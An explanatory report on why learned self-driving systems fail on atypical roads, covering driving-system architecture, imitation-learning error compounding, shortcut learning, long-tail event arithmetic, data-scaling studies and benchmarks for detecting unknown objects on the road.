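# Self-driving car failures on atypical roads and the limits of specialised learned driving systems

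## How learned driving systems work and what makes a road atypical

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driver's work. Many early versions followed rules that engineers wrote by hand. Most current ones are learned driving systems, whose behaviour comes largely from models that engineers train on recorded or simulated driving. These systems now handle ordinary city traffic well enough to carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. They still sometimes fail when they meet something rare, such as a strange object, standing water or a lane that roadworks have moved. Engineers call these rare situations the long tail of driving. Each kind is rare, but there are so many kinds that together they make up a noticeable share of what a car meets.

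Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, run mostly in the United States and China. The world fleet is about 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures in Dnews' *Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα*. Waymo, a sister company of Google, serves 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026, and it is adding about 50 million more each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Tesla said on 2 December that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not make clear whether this includes miles under human supervision.

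### One second of driving

Suppose a car is travelling down a residential street at 25 miles an hour, or about 11 metres per second. There is a parked van on the right and a cyclist ahead, and a ball rolls out from behind the van.

A self-driving system starts with its sensors. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* explains what each of the three kinds on its cars adds. Lidar measures the shape and distance of nearby objects by timing the return of laser pulses. Cameras capture colour and text, which are needed to read traffic lights and signs. Radar tracks speed and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust that obscures a camera. Tesla relies on cameras alone. Waymo says its mileage settles the old dispute over camera-only driving in favour of using all three sensors, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

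In the next stage, recognition, software turns the raw readings into a list of objects with their types, positions, sizes and speeds, such as a stationary van, a cyclist moving at 12 miles an hour, or a small round object crossing from right to left. Many cars also carry a high-definition map of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals, which engineers prepare before the car enters service. Waymo treats this map as a "prior", an expectation that the sensors can correct. The map also frees some of the onboard computer's capacity for whatever is new on the street, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

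The software then predicts what each object will do over the next few seconds. It usually predicts several possibilities, since the cyclist may ride straight on or swing out around the van. It chooses a path for the car based on those predictions, normally a series of positions with a time attached to each. Finally, a controller converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. The whole cycle repeats many times a second.

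A human driver who sees a ball would probably slow down because an unseen child may be running after it. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use this case in *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* to illustrate the kind of inference they think driving systems need. The child is not in the car's list of detected objects, so whether the car slows depends on what its designers wrote into the software or what its models learned in training.

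### Separate modules and end-to-end models

In the traditional design, recognition, prediction, planning and control are separate modules, and each passes its result to the next. Developers train the learned modules separately. For recognition, people label a very large set of images, for example by drawing a box around every cyclist, and an algorithm adjusts the network until its boxes match theirs. Prediction needs fewer labellers because a recording of traffic already shows what the cyclist did next. Planning has often relied on hand-written rules, though developers increasingly train that module too.

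Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in their research survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write that the chain is appealing because its clear division of labour helps engineers trace a failure to its source, but that its weakness lies in the connections between modules. A recognition module is scored on how well it detects objects in general, and that score may have little to do with how well the car plans. Each handover can also discard information. If the recognition module passes on only "small object, moving left", the planner cannot work out that the object is a toy.

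An end-to-end model is a single trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path or into steering and speed commands. PilotNet, a well-known example from 2016, learned from human demonstrations to turn images from a front camera directly into steering commands. Later models have more internal structure. UniAD, from 2023, still detects objects, builds a map and predicts motion, but its designers organised all of these stages around the final plan. Training passes errors in the planned path back through the earlier stages, so that recognition improves in the respects that matter for driving. However, Guan and colleagues point out that engineers may struggle to tell which part of a unified model went wrong.

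Software can check a planned path for collisions and road edges before the car follows it. This is much harder with a steering command alone, which is one reason most recent research models output paths.

Commercial systems do not all fall neatly on one side. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, Tesla uses an end-to-end network that it trains on video of human driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a mixture. Error signals pass through the whole model during training, as in an end-to-end design, but the model also produces explicit objects and lanes that other software can inspect, and a separate onboard layer checks every proposed path. (Waymo also combines its fast sensor model with a slower vision-language model, one that learns from images and text and can describe a scene in words.)

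*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) identifies imitation learning and reinforcement learning as the two main ways that models learn the driving itself in end-to-end research. In imitation learning, the model learns to reproduce what a human or expert driver did in a recording. Images alone are not enough for this in a city, because the same view of a junction can go with a left turn in one recording and a right turn in another. Conditional imitation solves this by giving the model a command such as "turn left" along with the image. Another technique first trains a teacher model in a simulator, with direct access to the exact position of every vehicle, and then trains a student model to copy the teacher from camera images alone. The student cannot learn to copy actions that depend on things its cameras do not show, such as braking for a car hidden behind a building.

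In reinforcement learning, a model learns to drive by trial and error in a simulator, adjusting to rewards for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones. This is useful because recordings of competent drivers contain few moments in which the car is already badly placed and has to recover, while a simulator can produce as many as engineers want. Guan and colleagues judge reinforcement learning most useful as a supplement to imitation, which remains the dominant method. The Chinese company Baidu says that Apollo World, the simulator it launched in November 2026, can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day, about what one test car with a safety driver covers in three years.

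### Automation levels and operating limits

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard source for the field's vocabulary, defines six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. Levels 2 and 4 are the most relevant to the evidence on atypical roads.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road, supervises the system and takes over when necessary. The definition explicitly allows for events that the system cannot recognise or respond to, which the driver must handle. About half of the world's new cars had Level 2 systems in 2025, according to Dnews. In China, the share had reached 70.5 percent of new passenger vehicles by July 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development*. At Level 4, the system does all of the driving within set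 limits and must bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong. The person inside is a passenger. Robotaxis without a human driver are Level 4.

The automation levels describe how driving tasks are divided between the human and the system, not how skilled the system is. SAE International observes that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades. Such a shuttle could not cope with a street that a good Level 2 system handles well.

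The shuttle and the robotaxi differ in their operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather, hours and other conditions for which the maker designs the system. A domain can be narrow in several respects at once. Waymo's Las Vegas service covered 24 square miles in October 2026, according to Waymo. In the same month Tesla moved the closing time of its Austin robotaxi service from 10 to 11 p.m. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) quotes Elon Musk as saying it ran no later because the company was still working on pets that are hard to see at night. Limits can also reflect business considerations, so a small service area is weak evidence of a technical weakness.

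A boundary on a map is simple to enforce, but limits on weather and road condition are harder because these can change during a trip. Under the taxonomy, a Level 4 system must determine when a change is serious enough to stop driving. An operational design domain that excludes deep water therefore protects passengers only if the car detects the water and recognises that it is deep.

A Level 5 car would have no such limits, but it would only be expected to handle conditions that a typically skilled human driver could manage. SAE International lists flooded roads, glare ice and white-out snow as conditions in which even a Level 5 car might have to pull over and wait, so a car that stops at a flood may be working correctly.

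A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state to which a system brings the car when it cannot or should not continue the trip. The car may park on the shoulder or even return to its depot, but stopping in its own lane can also meet the definition. The risk is minimal only relative to the circumstances, and a car stopped in a live lane can still block a bus or an ambulance.

A driverless car that meets a situation it cannot manage can often get information or advice from a person at a distance before it abandons the trip. This is called remote assistance. The car still does the driving, whereas in remote driving the distant person steers or brakes in real time. If the car comes upon unannounced roadworks, for example, a remote assistant can draw a new route around them, and the car follows it with its own steering and braking. A trip that ends well after remote assistance is therefore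 evidence about the competence of the car and the assistant together.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Developers test learned driving systems in open-loop and closed-loop tests. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines an open-loop test as one in which the model proposes a path from recorded sensor data and the tester compares that path with what the expert driver did. The car never follows the proposed path. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and each action affects what it encounters next.

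Open-loop tests are cheap and easy to repeat, and they use real sensor data, but the recording continues as if the human were still driving. If a model drifts 20 centimetres to the left, it starts the next moment back in the human's position, so the test cannot measure whether it would have recovered. The scoring can also penalise good driving, because a recording contains only one of several safe choices. If the human waited behind a cyclist and the model would have overtaken with plenty of room, the model loses points. Closed-loop tests capture recovery and interaction, but the simulator's images may look wrong and its other drivers may behave oddly.

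Some tests fall between the two. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the model drives freely through a simulated scene while the other vehicles repeat the recorded movements of real traffic and do not react, even if the model's car brakes right in front of them. Waymo uses the term "open-loop" for replays in which the traffic does not respond to the car, so readers need to check how an "open-loop" test was run before comparing its result with another.

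### Five kinds of atypical situation

An atypical situation is an object, surface, road layout, rule or event that is rare in, or absent from, the data on which a system trained. The word describes a relation between a road and a training set. Snow is atypical for a model that learned in Phoenix and routine for one that learned in Oslo. Five kinds cover most of the cases that researchers and investigators have examined:

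- An unexpected object. A large empty bag lies in the lane. In SAE International's example the car stops because the bag appears too big to drive over, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras and tells it to go on.
- An unfamiliar surface or terrain. Water covers the road at a dip, or the tarmac gives way to a rutted track. The way ahead may be free of obstacles and still be impassable.
- A changed layout or rule. A police officer at a collision waves traffic through a red light. The signal and the lane markings are in perfect order, and for the moment they do not apply.
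- Degraded sensing. Fog, glare, dirt on a lens or plain darkness weakens the information that reaches the software. Musk's case was "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark", where the animal is ordinary and the trouble is the contrast.
- An event that strikes many cars at once. A power cut darkens every traffic light in a district. One car at one dark junction can wait for advice, but a hundred cars that ask in the same five minutes may overwhelm the people who answer.

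The kinds overlap in practice. A rainstorm can flood an underpass, hide the lane lines and close three streets within half an hour, affecting every car in the fleet. They are still worth distinguishing because they strain different parts of the system. For example, more remote assistants would help with the power cut but wouldn't improve what a camera can see in fog.

### Specialised and general competence

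A learned driving system's competence may be specialised or general. Specialised competence is skill at one trained task under familiar conditions, while general competence is the ability to handle new tasks and conditions using knowledge gained elsewhere. Yu and colleagues draw a similar line between "pattern matching" and "genuine comprehension", but those terms imply a view of what happens inside the model, which is harder to establish than what the car does.

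A system might slow down for a ball in a residential street because its training data held many balls with children close behind, or because it can draw on broader knowledge about children and toys. The car would slow in both cases, so a test with a ball cannot distinguish between them. A test with a kite, a runaway pushchair or a paper boat in the gutter might, if the training data contained nothing similar.

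## Theory: why training on typical driving leaves gaps

Learned driving systems get much of their skill by imitating recorded human drivers, and the recordings leave gaps for two reasons. The car's small errors carry it into positions the human drivers were never in, and it meets rare events that those drivers never met. Theorists have exact results about the effect of these errors, but for rare events they have mostly arithmetic, which is discouraging.

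### How small errors compound

Ordinary machine learning assumes that a model will meet the same mix of cases in use as in training. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that imitation breaks this assumption, because each action affects what the model sees next. If a car steers slightly too far left, it then sees the road from a position slightly too far left. If no driver in the training data was ever in that position, the car's next action is more likely to be wrong too.

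Ross and Bagnell put a limit on the damage. Divide a drive into T steps and give each step a cost between 0 (faultless) and 1. Let e be the model's average error rate per step in the states that the expert visits, which a developer can estimate from recordings held back from training. Then:

cost of the model ≤ cost of the expert + T²e

Until its first mistake, the model is where the expert would have been, so the chance that it makes a mistake at some point in the drive is at most Te. After a mistake it may be somewhere unfamiliar, where e does not limit its error rate, so the bound uses the maximum penalty of 1 for every remaining step. At most T steps remain, so the expected extra penalty is at most T times Te, or T²e.

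Suppose that e is 0.0001 and T is 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second. The chance of a mistake during the drive is about 1 in 100. If the car recovers at once, a mistake costs 1 and the expected extra cost is 0.01. If a mistake ruins everything after it, it can cost up to 100 and the expected extra cost is up to 1. That figure assumes that mistakes come right at the start, and it falls to about 0.5 if they are spread evenly over the drive. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the expected extra cost if the car recovers at once and quadruples it if a mistake ruins the rest of the drive.

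Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, described a training method that gets close to the lower figure. They called it DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, and it works like this:

1. Train a model on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the model drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those states.
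4. Add the answers to the dataset, train again on all of it, and repeat.

After enough rounds, the data covers the positions that the model's own driving leads to. The extra cost is then roughly uTe, where e is now the error rate in the states the model reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. On a wide, empty road a good driver can undo a swerve in a second, so u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. On a cliff edge nobody can undo it, so u can be as large as T and DAgger loses its advantage. The method is also awkward to use on public roads, since somebody has to let a half-trained car drift into danger to find out where it goes.

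The T²e bound describes a worst case, in which the car never recovers and every later step is as bad as possible. Nobody can tighten the bound in general, because Ross and colleagues cite constructed problems that reach it. Real driving is less severe, because a car 20 centimetres off centre is usually somewhere that many human drivers have also been.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain imitation, without corrections from the expert, can keep the imitator's shortfall relative to the expert proportional to the number of steps, T. The training has to penalise the model according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action, and the expert has to act consistently. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse relative to the expert. However, the proof assumes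 that some setting of the model reproduces the expert exactly. That is a strong assumption when the expert is a human driver, who may be reacting to a sound or a half-remembered pothole.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about actions that vary continuously, such as a steering angle. They constructed systems in which disturbances die away by themselves, and proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator can still make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. In their simulation of one such system, applying no control outperformed every learned policy. An imitator can avoid this problem by committing to several actions at a time (action chunking), by choosing among actions with a more complex kind of randomness, or by learning from expert recordings that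 cover a wide enough spread of states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops the chunking and data-collection remedies further. Since steering and braking are continuous, the exponential-error result seems closer to driving than the one from Foster and colleagues, but it concerns deliberately hard cases, and many current driving models already use one of the remedies.

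None of these results is evidence that a model will drive correctly on a flooded road, because developers measure e in the states that the expert visited. If those states include no floods, a model can have an e close to zero and still do the wrong thing at every flood.

### Learning the wrong cue

A model can also choose the right action in training for the wrong reason, which is called shortcut learning. The model relies on a cue that often accompanies the right action in the training data, rather than on what makes the action right. Researchers described several cases in driving models in the late 2010s.

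de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with two models that learn from the same video of a human driver. One model's view includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. That model can score well in training by braking whenever the light is on. On the road it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after the brake does. The model that cannot see the dashboard has to find another cue, such as the pedestrian, and drives well. Extra information has made the driving worse. The authors call this causal misidentification, or causal confusion, since the model treats an effect of braking as its cause.

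Testing on more recordings of the same driver will not expose the mistake, because the light and the braking also go together in those recordings. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A model that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that did not (0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). When the two models drove, the one given the path covered about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions as the other, though the collision counts varied widely. De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then finding the right subset by letting the network drive or by asking the expert about selected states.

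Waymo ran into the same problem with a system meant for real roads. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a planner on 30 million examples, or about 60 days of continuous driving. Its input was an overhead drawing of the road, the traffic lights and the other vehicles, so it did not have to interpret camera images. With pure imitation, the planner still got stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it, when it could have edged past. The researchers also warned that such a planner might learn to stop at a stop sign only if its recent motion showed that it was already slowing down, in which case it would never stop when driving by itself.

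ChauffeurNet hid the car's past motion in half of the training examples, which forced the network to look for other cues. To teach the network to recover from drift, it shifted recorded paths sideways by up to half a metre, rotated the car's heading, and added a smooth return to the original route. Some of the altered paths ran off the road or into other cars, and the training penalised those outcomes directly because the real recordings contained no collisions. The model drove a real car through turns, stop signs and traffic lights.

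These models are old and their particular faults have known fixes, but the hazard remains. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) deliberately left the car's past motion out of the NVIDIA driving model described in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, on the grounds that it can reveal too much about what comes next. Such a fix also requires an engineer to suspect the cue, which is hard when a shortcut works almost everywhere and the car hasn't yet reached a road where it fails.

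### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose one road encounter in a hundred involves something unusual. That 1% could come from ten kinds of event that each happen once in 1,000 encounters, such as a double-parked lorry or a cyclist riding against the traffic. It could also come from 10,000 kinds that each happen once in a million encounters, such as a sofa in the lane, a loose horse or a burst water main.

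Experience helps a fleet much less when unusual events are spread over many kinds. After 100,000 encounters, a fleet that faces only ten kinds has met each of them about 100 times. For a fleet that faces 10,000 kinds, the probability of having missed any particular one is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000, or about 0.905, so about 9,050 kinds are still unseen. That fleet has recorded about 1,000 unusual events, but even if its developers learned everything they could from each of them, the rate of events of a new kind would have dropped only from 1 in 100 encounters to 1 in 110.

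In this invented example, ten times as much driving would leave about 3,700 kinds unseen, and a hundred times as much would leave practically none. But a real tail probably includes kinds that occur once in a billion encounters or less, and it keeps growing as people invent new vehicles and new uses for them.

No developer knows the true number of kinds, but it is possible to estimate the chance that the next encounter will be of a kind not seen before. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of encounters. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked this out from their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. In the example, about 905 of the 10,000 kinds will have turned up exactly once after 100,000 encounters, so the estimate is 0.00905, or 1 in 110, which matches the direct calculation. With only ten common kinds, none would have turned up just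 once, and the estimate would be zero.

The Good–Turing estimate is useful because a developer can calculate it from the fleet's own logs. But the result depends on how the developer classifies events, such as whether a sofa and a mattress count as the same kind. The formula also assumes that future encounters come from the same mix as past ones, which stops being true when the service expands to a city with snow. And it doesn't account for how dangerous the surprises are.

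Developers commonly test a self-driving car on the road, wait for something to go wrong, fix it and resume testing. In 2018, Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that this works well when a few frequent problems cause most of the failures. If the failures come from a heavy tail of very rare problems, each fix removes only a little of the risk and progress stalls, possibly before the car is safe enough. Koopman concluded that an autonomous car also needs to detect when it has encountered something new and stay safe while the right response is uncertain.

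A heavy tail of events is a much smaller problem for a system that generalises well. The calculation assumes that a model must learn each of the 10,000 kinds of event separately. If a model that has encountered a sofa can also handle a mattress, a fridge and a roll of carpet, it might have to learn only a few hundred kinds, and the tail would be manageable.

### What more data buys

Several research groups have measured how driving models improve with more data. They usually find a power law, in which each doubling of the data removes about the same fraction of the error that more data can remove. According to the fitted curve, some error would remain no matter how much more of the same kind of data was added.

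The largest of these studies is Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). It used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles, to train 84 models of between 900,000 and 118 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The models learned to predict how the car and other road users would move over the next 11 seconds. As model size, data and computing power grew together, the prediction error fell along a power law plus a constant. The models then drove in 30-second simulated scenarios that the researchers had picked for variety and interest. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had. Failures fell along a similar curve.

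Naumann and colleagues used less data but worked directly from camera images. They trained the same type of model on ten datasets, ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours, and measured how far its predicted position three seconds ahead was from where the human driver went. The error fell by about 40 percent over that 512-fold increase in data. By their fitted curve, each doubling removed about a quarter of the error that more data could still remove, but little of that error was left by 8,192 hours. A further 1 percent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3 percent about 29,000, and 5 percent about 273,000. These diminishing returns are partly due to the small network they used, since a larger one reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours.

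The two studies differ on whether better predictions lead to better driving. In NVIDIA's simulated tests on two highway routes with hardly any traffic, the distance the model drove before leaving the road levelled off at around one kilometre after 256 hours of training data. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to the problem Ross and Bagnell described, in which the car reaches states it never trained on, and they suggest DAgger as one remedy. Waymo's models choose from a fixed list of small movements instead of outputting exact positions, which Baniodeh and colleagues suspect may limit compounding errors. The inputs and simulators also differed, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

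Neither study provides much evidence about rare events. Baniodeh and colleagues note that ordinary behaviour such as driving straight dominates their data. Their recordings include road closures and emergency vehicles, but they report no separate results for these. Their models also received processed lists of road users and map features, so the tests could not show what happens when the recognition stage misses a strange object. In the NVIDIA data, lane keeping made up 91.8 percent of the driving. With the full 8,192 hours, the average error was 0.88 metres for lane keeping and 1.73 metres for turns, which are a routine part of driving. An event that occurs once in a million encounters would barely change either study's curve, even if the model got it wrong every time.

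Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained models on up to about 80,000 traffic scenes, then trained simple classifiers to decode a model's predictions of where nearby cars would go from its internal activity. With more data, the imitation model got better at disregarding distant, irrelevant cars, but it did not learn to pick out the dangerous one in time. In runs that ended in a collision, the signal for the other car became strong only in the last second.

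The researchers also removed all the other cars from the scenes, which should have made driving easier, but the models left the road more often. They seem to have learned another shortcut, relying on surrounding traffic to tell where the road went. The effect shrank with more data but did not disappear. These are small research models, and a commercial system may well do better. Still, the study is good evidence that a model's average error can fall even as it anticipates poorly in the moments that matter.

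### Ways around the argument

The argument so far assumes that developers collect data on events only as often as they occur on the road, that the model learns only from what good drivers did, and that it needs separate training examples for each kind of event. Developers are trying to overcome all three limitations.

Developers don't have to collect data at random. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sorted a pool of driving clips into groups, ran small trials to estimate how quickly each group improved the model, and always took the next clip from the group with the largest expected gain. On one dataset, their method matched random selection with over 80 percent fewer clips. Clips from Boston and Singapore helped most at the start, Pittsburgh's kept helping for longer, and Las Vegas's added the least. This undermines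 any forecast that extrapolates from random collection, including NVIDIA's forecast of 273,000 hours. But the method can only choose among clips already recorded, and it selected them to raise the overall driving score, not to cover rare events.

Test cars also record how other road users drive, which adds to the supply of training data. Baniodeh and colleagues found that ten miles of this data improved their model about as much as two or three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's own drivers.

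Reinforcement learning in a simulator does much to solve the compounding problem, because the car practises recovering. One version is self-play, in which copies of the same model drive all the cars and learn from the trouble they cause one another. In a comparison by Jeon and colleagues, a reinforcement-learning model trained on at most 10,000 scenes collided far less often than their imitation model and covered 99 percent of the distance to its goals. The scenes had no traffic lights, and in its few collisions this model also registered the other car late. Simulation helps less with the long tail, because self-play can produce strange encounters between cars but not hazards that nobody has built into the simulator, such as a flooded underpass.

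Broad pretraining is the most direct challenge to the idea that a driving system must be trained on every kind of event it will face. A vision-language model's training data already includes sofas, horses and floods, though not from a driver's viewpoint. In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) took two large pretrained vision-language models and trained them to drive on 70,000, 700,000 and 70 million video frames. Pretraining did not guarantee good driving. Even with the most data, one of the two models predicted the human driver's path less accurately than a specialised network less than a hundredth of its size, with 50 million parameters.

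That model improved markedly when it also learned to predict camera images. With training on driving actions alone, its average path error barely changed between 700,000 and 70 million frames, falling from 1.54 to 1.48 metres. With image prediction added, the error fell from 1.60 to 1.06 metres, probably because an image contains far more to learn from than a handful of path positions. The other pretrained model kept improving without the extra task. At the largest scale, adding the task improved its accuracy by only about 4 percent, although its collision rate fell by 16 percent.

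The evaluation used 100 challenging scenarios, which is closer to the long tail than an average over ordinary traffic. But the training data had also been deliberately enriched with challenging and safety-critical events, so the gains may come from practice on similar cases. To find out whether broad knowledge can make up for missing examples, researchers would have to leave one kind of event out of the driving data entirely and then test the system on it.

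## Perception tests: objects the system was never taught to name

For about ten years, researchers have tested the recognition stage by training a model on ordinary street scenes, showing it a road with something on it that the training images did not contain, and measuring whether the model detects it. Scores have risen greatly, but mostly on clear images in which the tester has already marked out the road.

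### Why a sofa comes out as a car

Many of these models learned from Cityscapes, a collection of European street images with every pixel labelled by hand. Tests on it use 19 classes, such as road, car, person and building. A segmentation model trained this way gives each pixel of a new image one of these classes. It has no class for "something else", so it has to label a sofa in the lane as a car, a wall, the road or a patchwork of several. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a tiger that a leading model of the time labelled as a person with high confidence.

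Models that draw boxes around objects can also fail to box the sofa. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *CODA* that training usually treats unlisted objects as background because nobody boxed them in the training images. This mistake is more dangerous than taking the sofa for a parked vehicle, which the car would still try to avoid. If the car takes the sofa for road, it may drive into it.

Confidence looks like a safeguard, since the car could slow down whenever its best label is doubtful. But a standard classifier works out its confidence by comparing the classes with one another. The network gives each class k a score f(k), and the softmax formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

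confidence in class k = e^f(k) ÷ (the sum of e^f(j) over all classes j)

Suppose a model is trained to recognise only cars, people and road, and it gives a sofa scores of 8, 2 and 1 for those classes. Its confidence in "car" is 99.7 percent. Scores of 1, −5 and −6 would produce the same confidence, because only the gaps between the scores matter. The confidence can therefore be close to 100 percent even if the object is a poor match for the class.

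Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a stronger result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network consists of units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. It divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region its class scores change linearly. Multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From then on the gaps between the scores keep growing, and the confidence in one class approaches 100 percent.

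Pixel values have an upper limit, so no photograph can go that far, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images. But it shows that this design has no built-in tendency to become less confident as inputs get stranger. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an extra class whose score provably exceeds the others far from the training data. However, an image of a sofa on an ordinary street is probably not far away in this sense, because most of the image is familiar.

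### Four benchmarks

For *Lost and Found* (2016), Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues placed 37 types of obstacle, including a pallet, a tyre and a football, on roads in 13 settings. They filmed them from a car with a pair of cameras and labelled 2,104 frames. Their detector compared the two camera views to test whether each small patch of the scene lay flat like a road or stood up like an obstacle, without trying to identify the object.

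This method could detect objects 5 centimetres high from 20 metres away. When set to cover about 40 percent of the average obstacle's area, it made about three false detections per frame, and neither it nor the rival methods found a low square timber. A car travelling at 25 miles an hour can stop within 20 metres, but one braking hard from 70 needs roughly 65 metres, not counting reaction time.

Later benchmarks mostly use two measures, which Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) define in their survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*. A detector gives each pixel an anomaly score and flags the pixels that score above a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects, and recall is the share of unknown-object pixels that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision.

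- Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 100 percent, and random guessing scores about the share of pixels that belong to unknown objects, which is often well below 1 percent.
- For the false-positive rate at 95% detection, the tester sets the threshold so that the detector flags 95 percent of the unknown-object pixels. The rate is the share of ordinary pixels that it then flags as well.

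Fishyscapes applied these measures to 1,000 Cityscapes images with pasted-in sofas, cows, boats and other objects, and to 275 real images from Lost and Found. Softmax confidence had an average precision of 12.9 percent on the pasted objects and 1.8 percent on the real ones. The best method on pasted objects scored 62.1 percent on them but 4.3 percent on the real ones. Blum and colleagues attribute such gaps to the small size of the real obstacles and the unfamiliar look of the streets. Good results on pasted objects are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on real roads.

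Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, used only real images and kept the correct answers private so that developers could not tune their methods to them. One set has 100 images with unknown objects anywhere in the scene. The other has 327 images of obstacles on the road, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. They scored detection by object as well as by pixel, because a few large objects can dominate a pixel count. On the obstacle images, the best early method had a pixel-level average precision of 85.1 percent, but it missed 136 of the 388 obstacles and made 151 false detections, even under the most lenient matching rule.

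CODA tested ordinary box-drawing detectors. From more than a million recorded scenes, Li and colleagues selected 1,500 that contained almost 6,000 unusual objects of 34 classes. The best detector had an average recall of 12.8 percent, compared with 40.4 percent on the dataset it was trained on. Average recall is the share of objects found, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how well the box must fit. The figure exaggerates the problem for a commercial car. Most of the unusual objects were cones and barriers, which a developer could add to the classes the detector is taught. In most of the scenes, the selection process had also removed objects that an existing detector recognised.

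### Ways of flagging the unknown

Confidence scores are the simplest method, and SegmentMeIfYouCan confirms that they work badly. Measuring disagreement among several networks did even worse in its tests, with an average precision of 1.1 percent on the obstacle images.

Reconstruction methods redraw the scene from the model's own labels and compare the result with the camera image. If the model labelled a sofa as road, the redrawn image shows tarmac where the camera image shows a sofa, and the method flags the difference. These methods also raise false alarms on complex or repetitive textures, which are hard to redraw.

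A third approach adds unknown objects to training. Developers cut objects out of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, paste them into street scenes, and train the network to be uncertain about them. When Shoeb and colleagues tested this on a single network design, average precision on the obstacle images rose from 42.7 to 81.5 percent.

They also warn that a detector may overfit to the objects it was trained on. In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) identify a related shortcut, in which the detector learns to look for unfamiliar textures. Such a detector may miss a rubbish bin in the middle of a lane because the bin's texture is familiar. Mu and colleagues made over 6,000 training images by moving bins and similar items from the same street scenes onto the road. This raised average precision on another benchmark, RoadAnomaly, from 92.1 to 94.1 percent, though the detector still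 gave false alarms for a carriage and for distant mountains.

Mask-based methods, such as RbA ("rejected by all"), use a network that divides the image into regions and then predicts a class for each. They flag any pixel that falls outside every region of a known class, so the network can in effect reject every label on its list.

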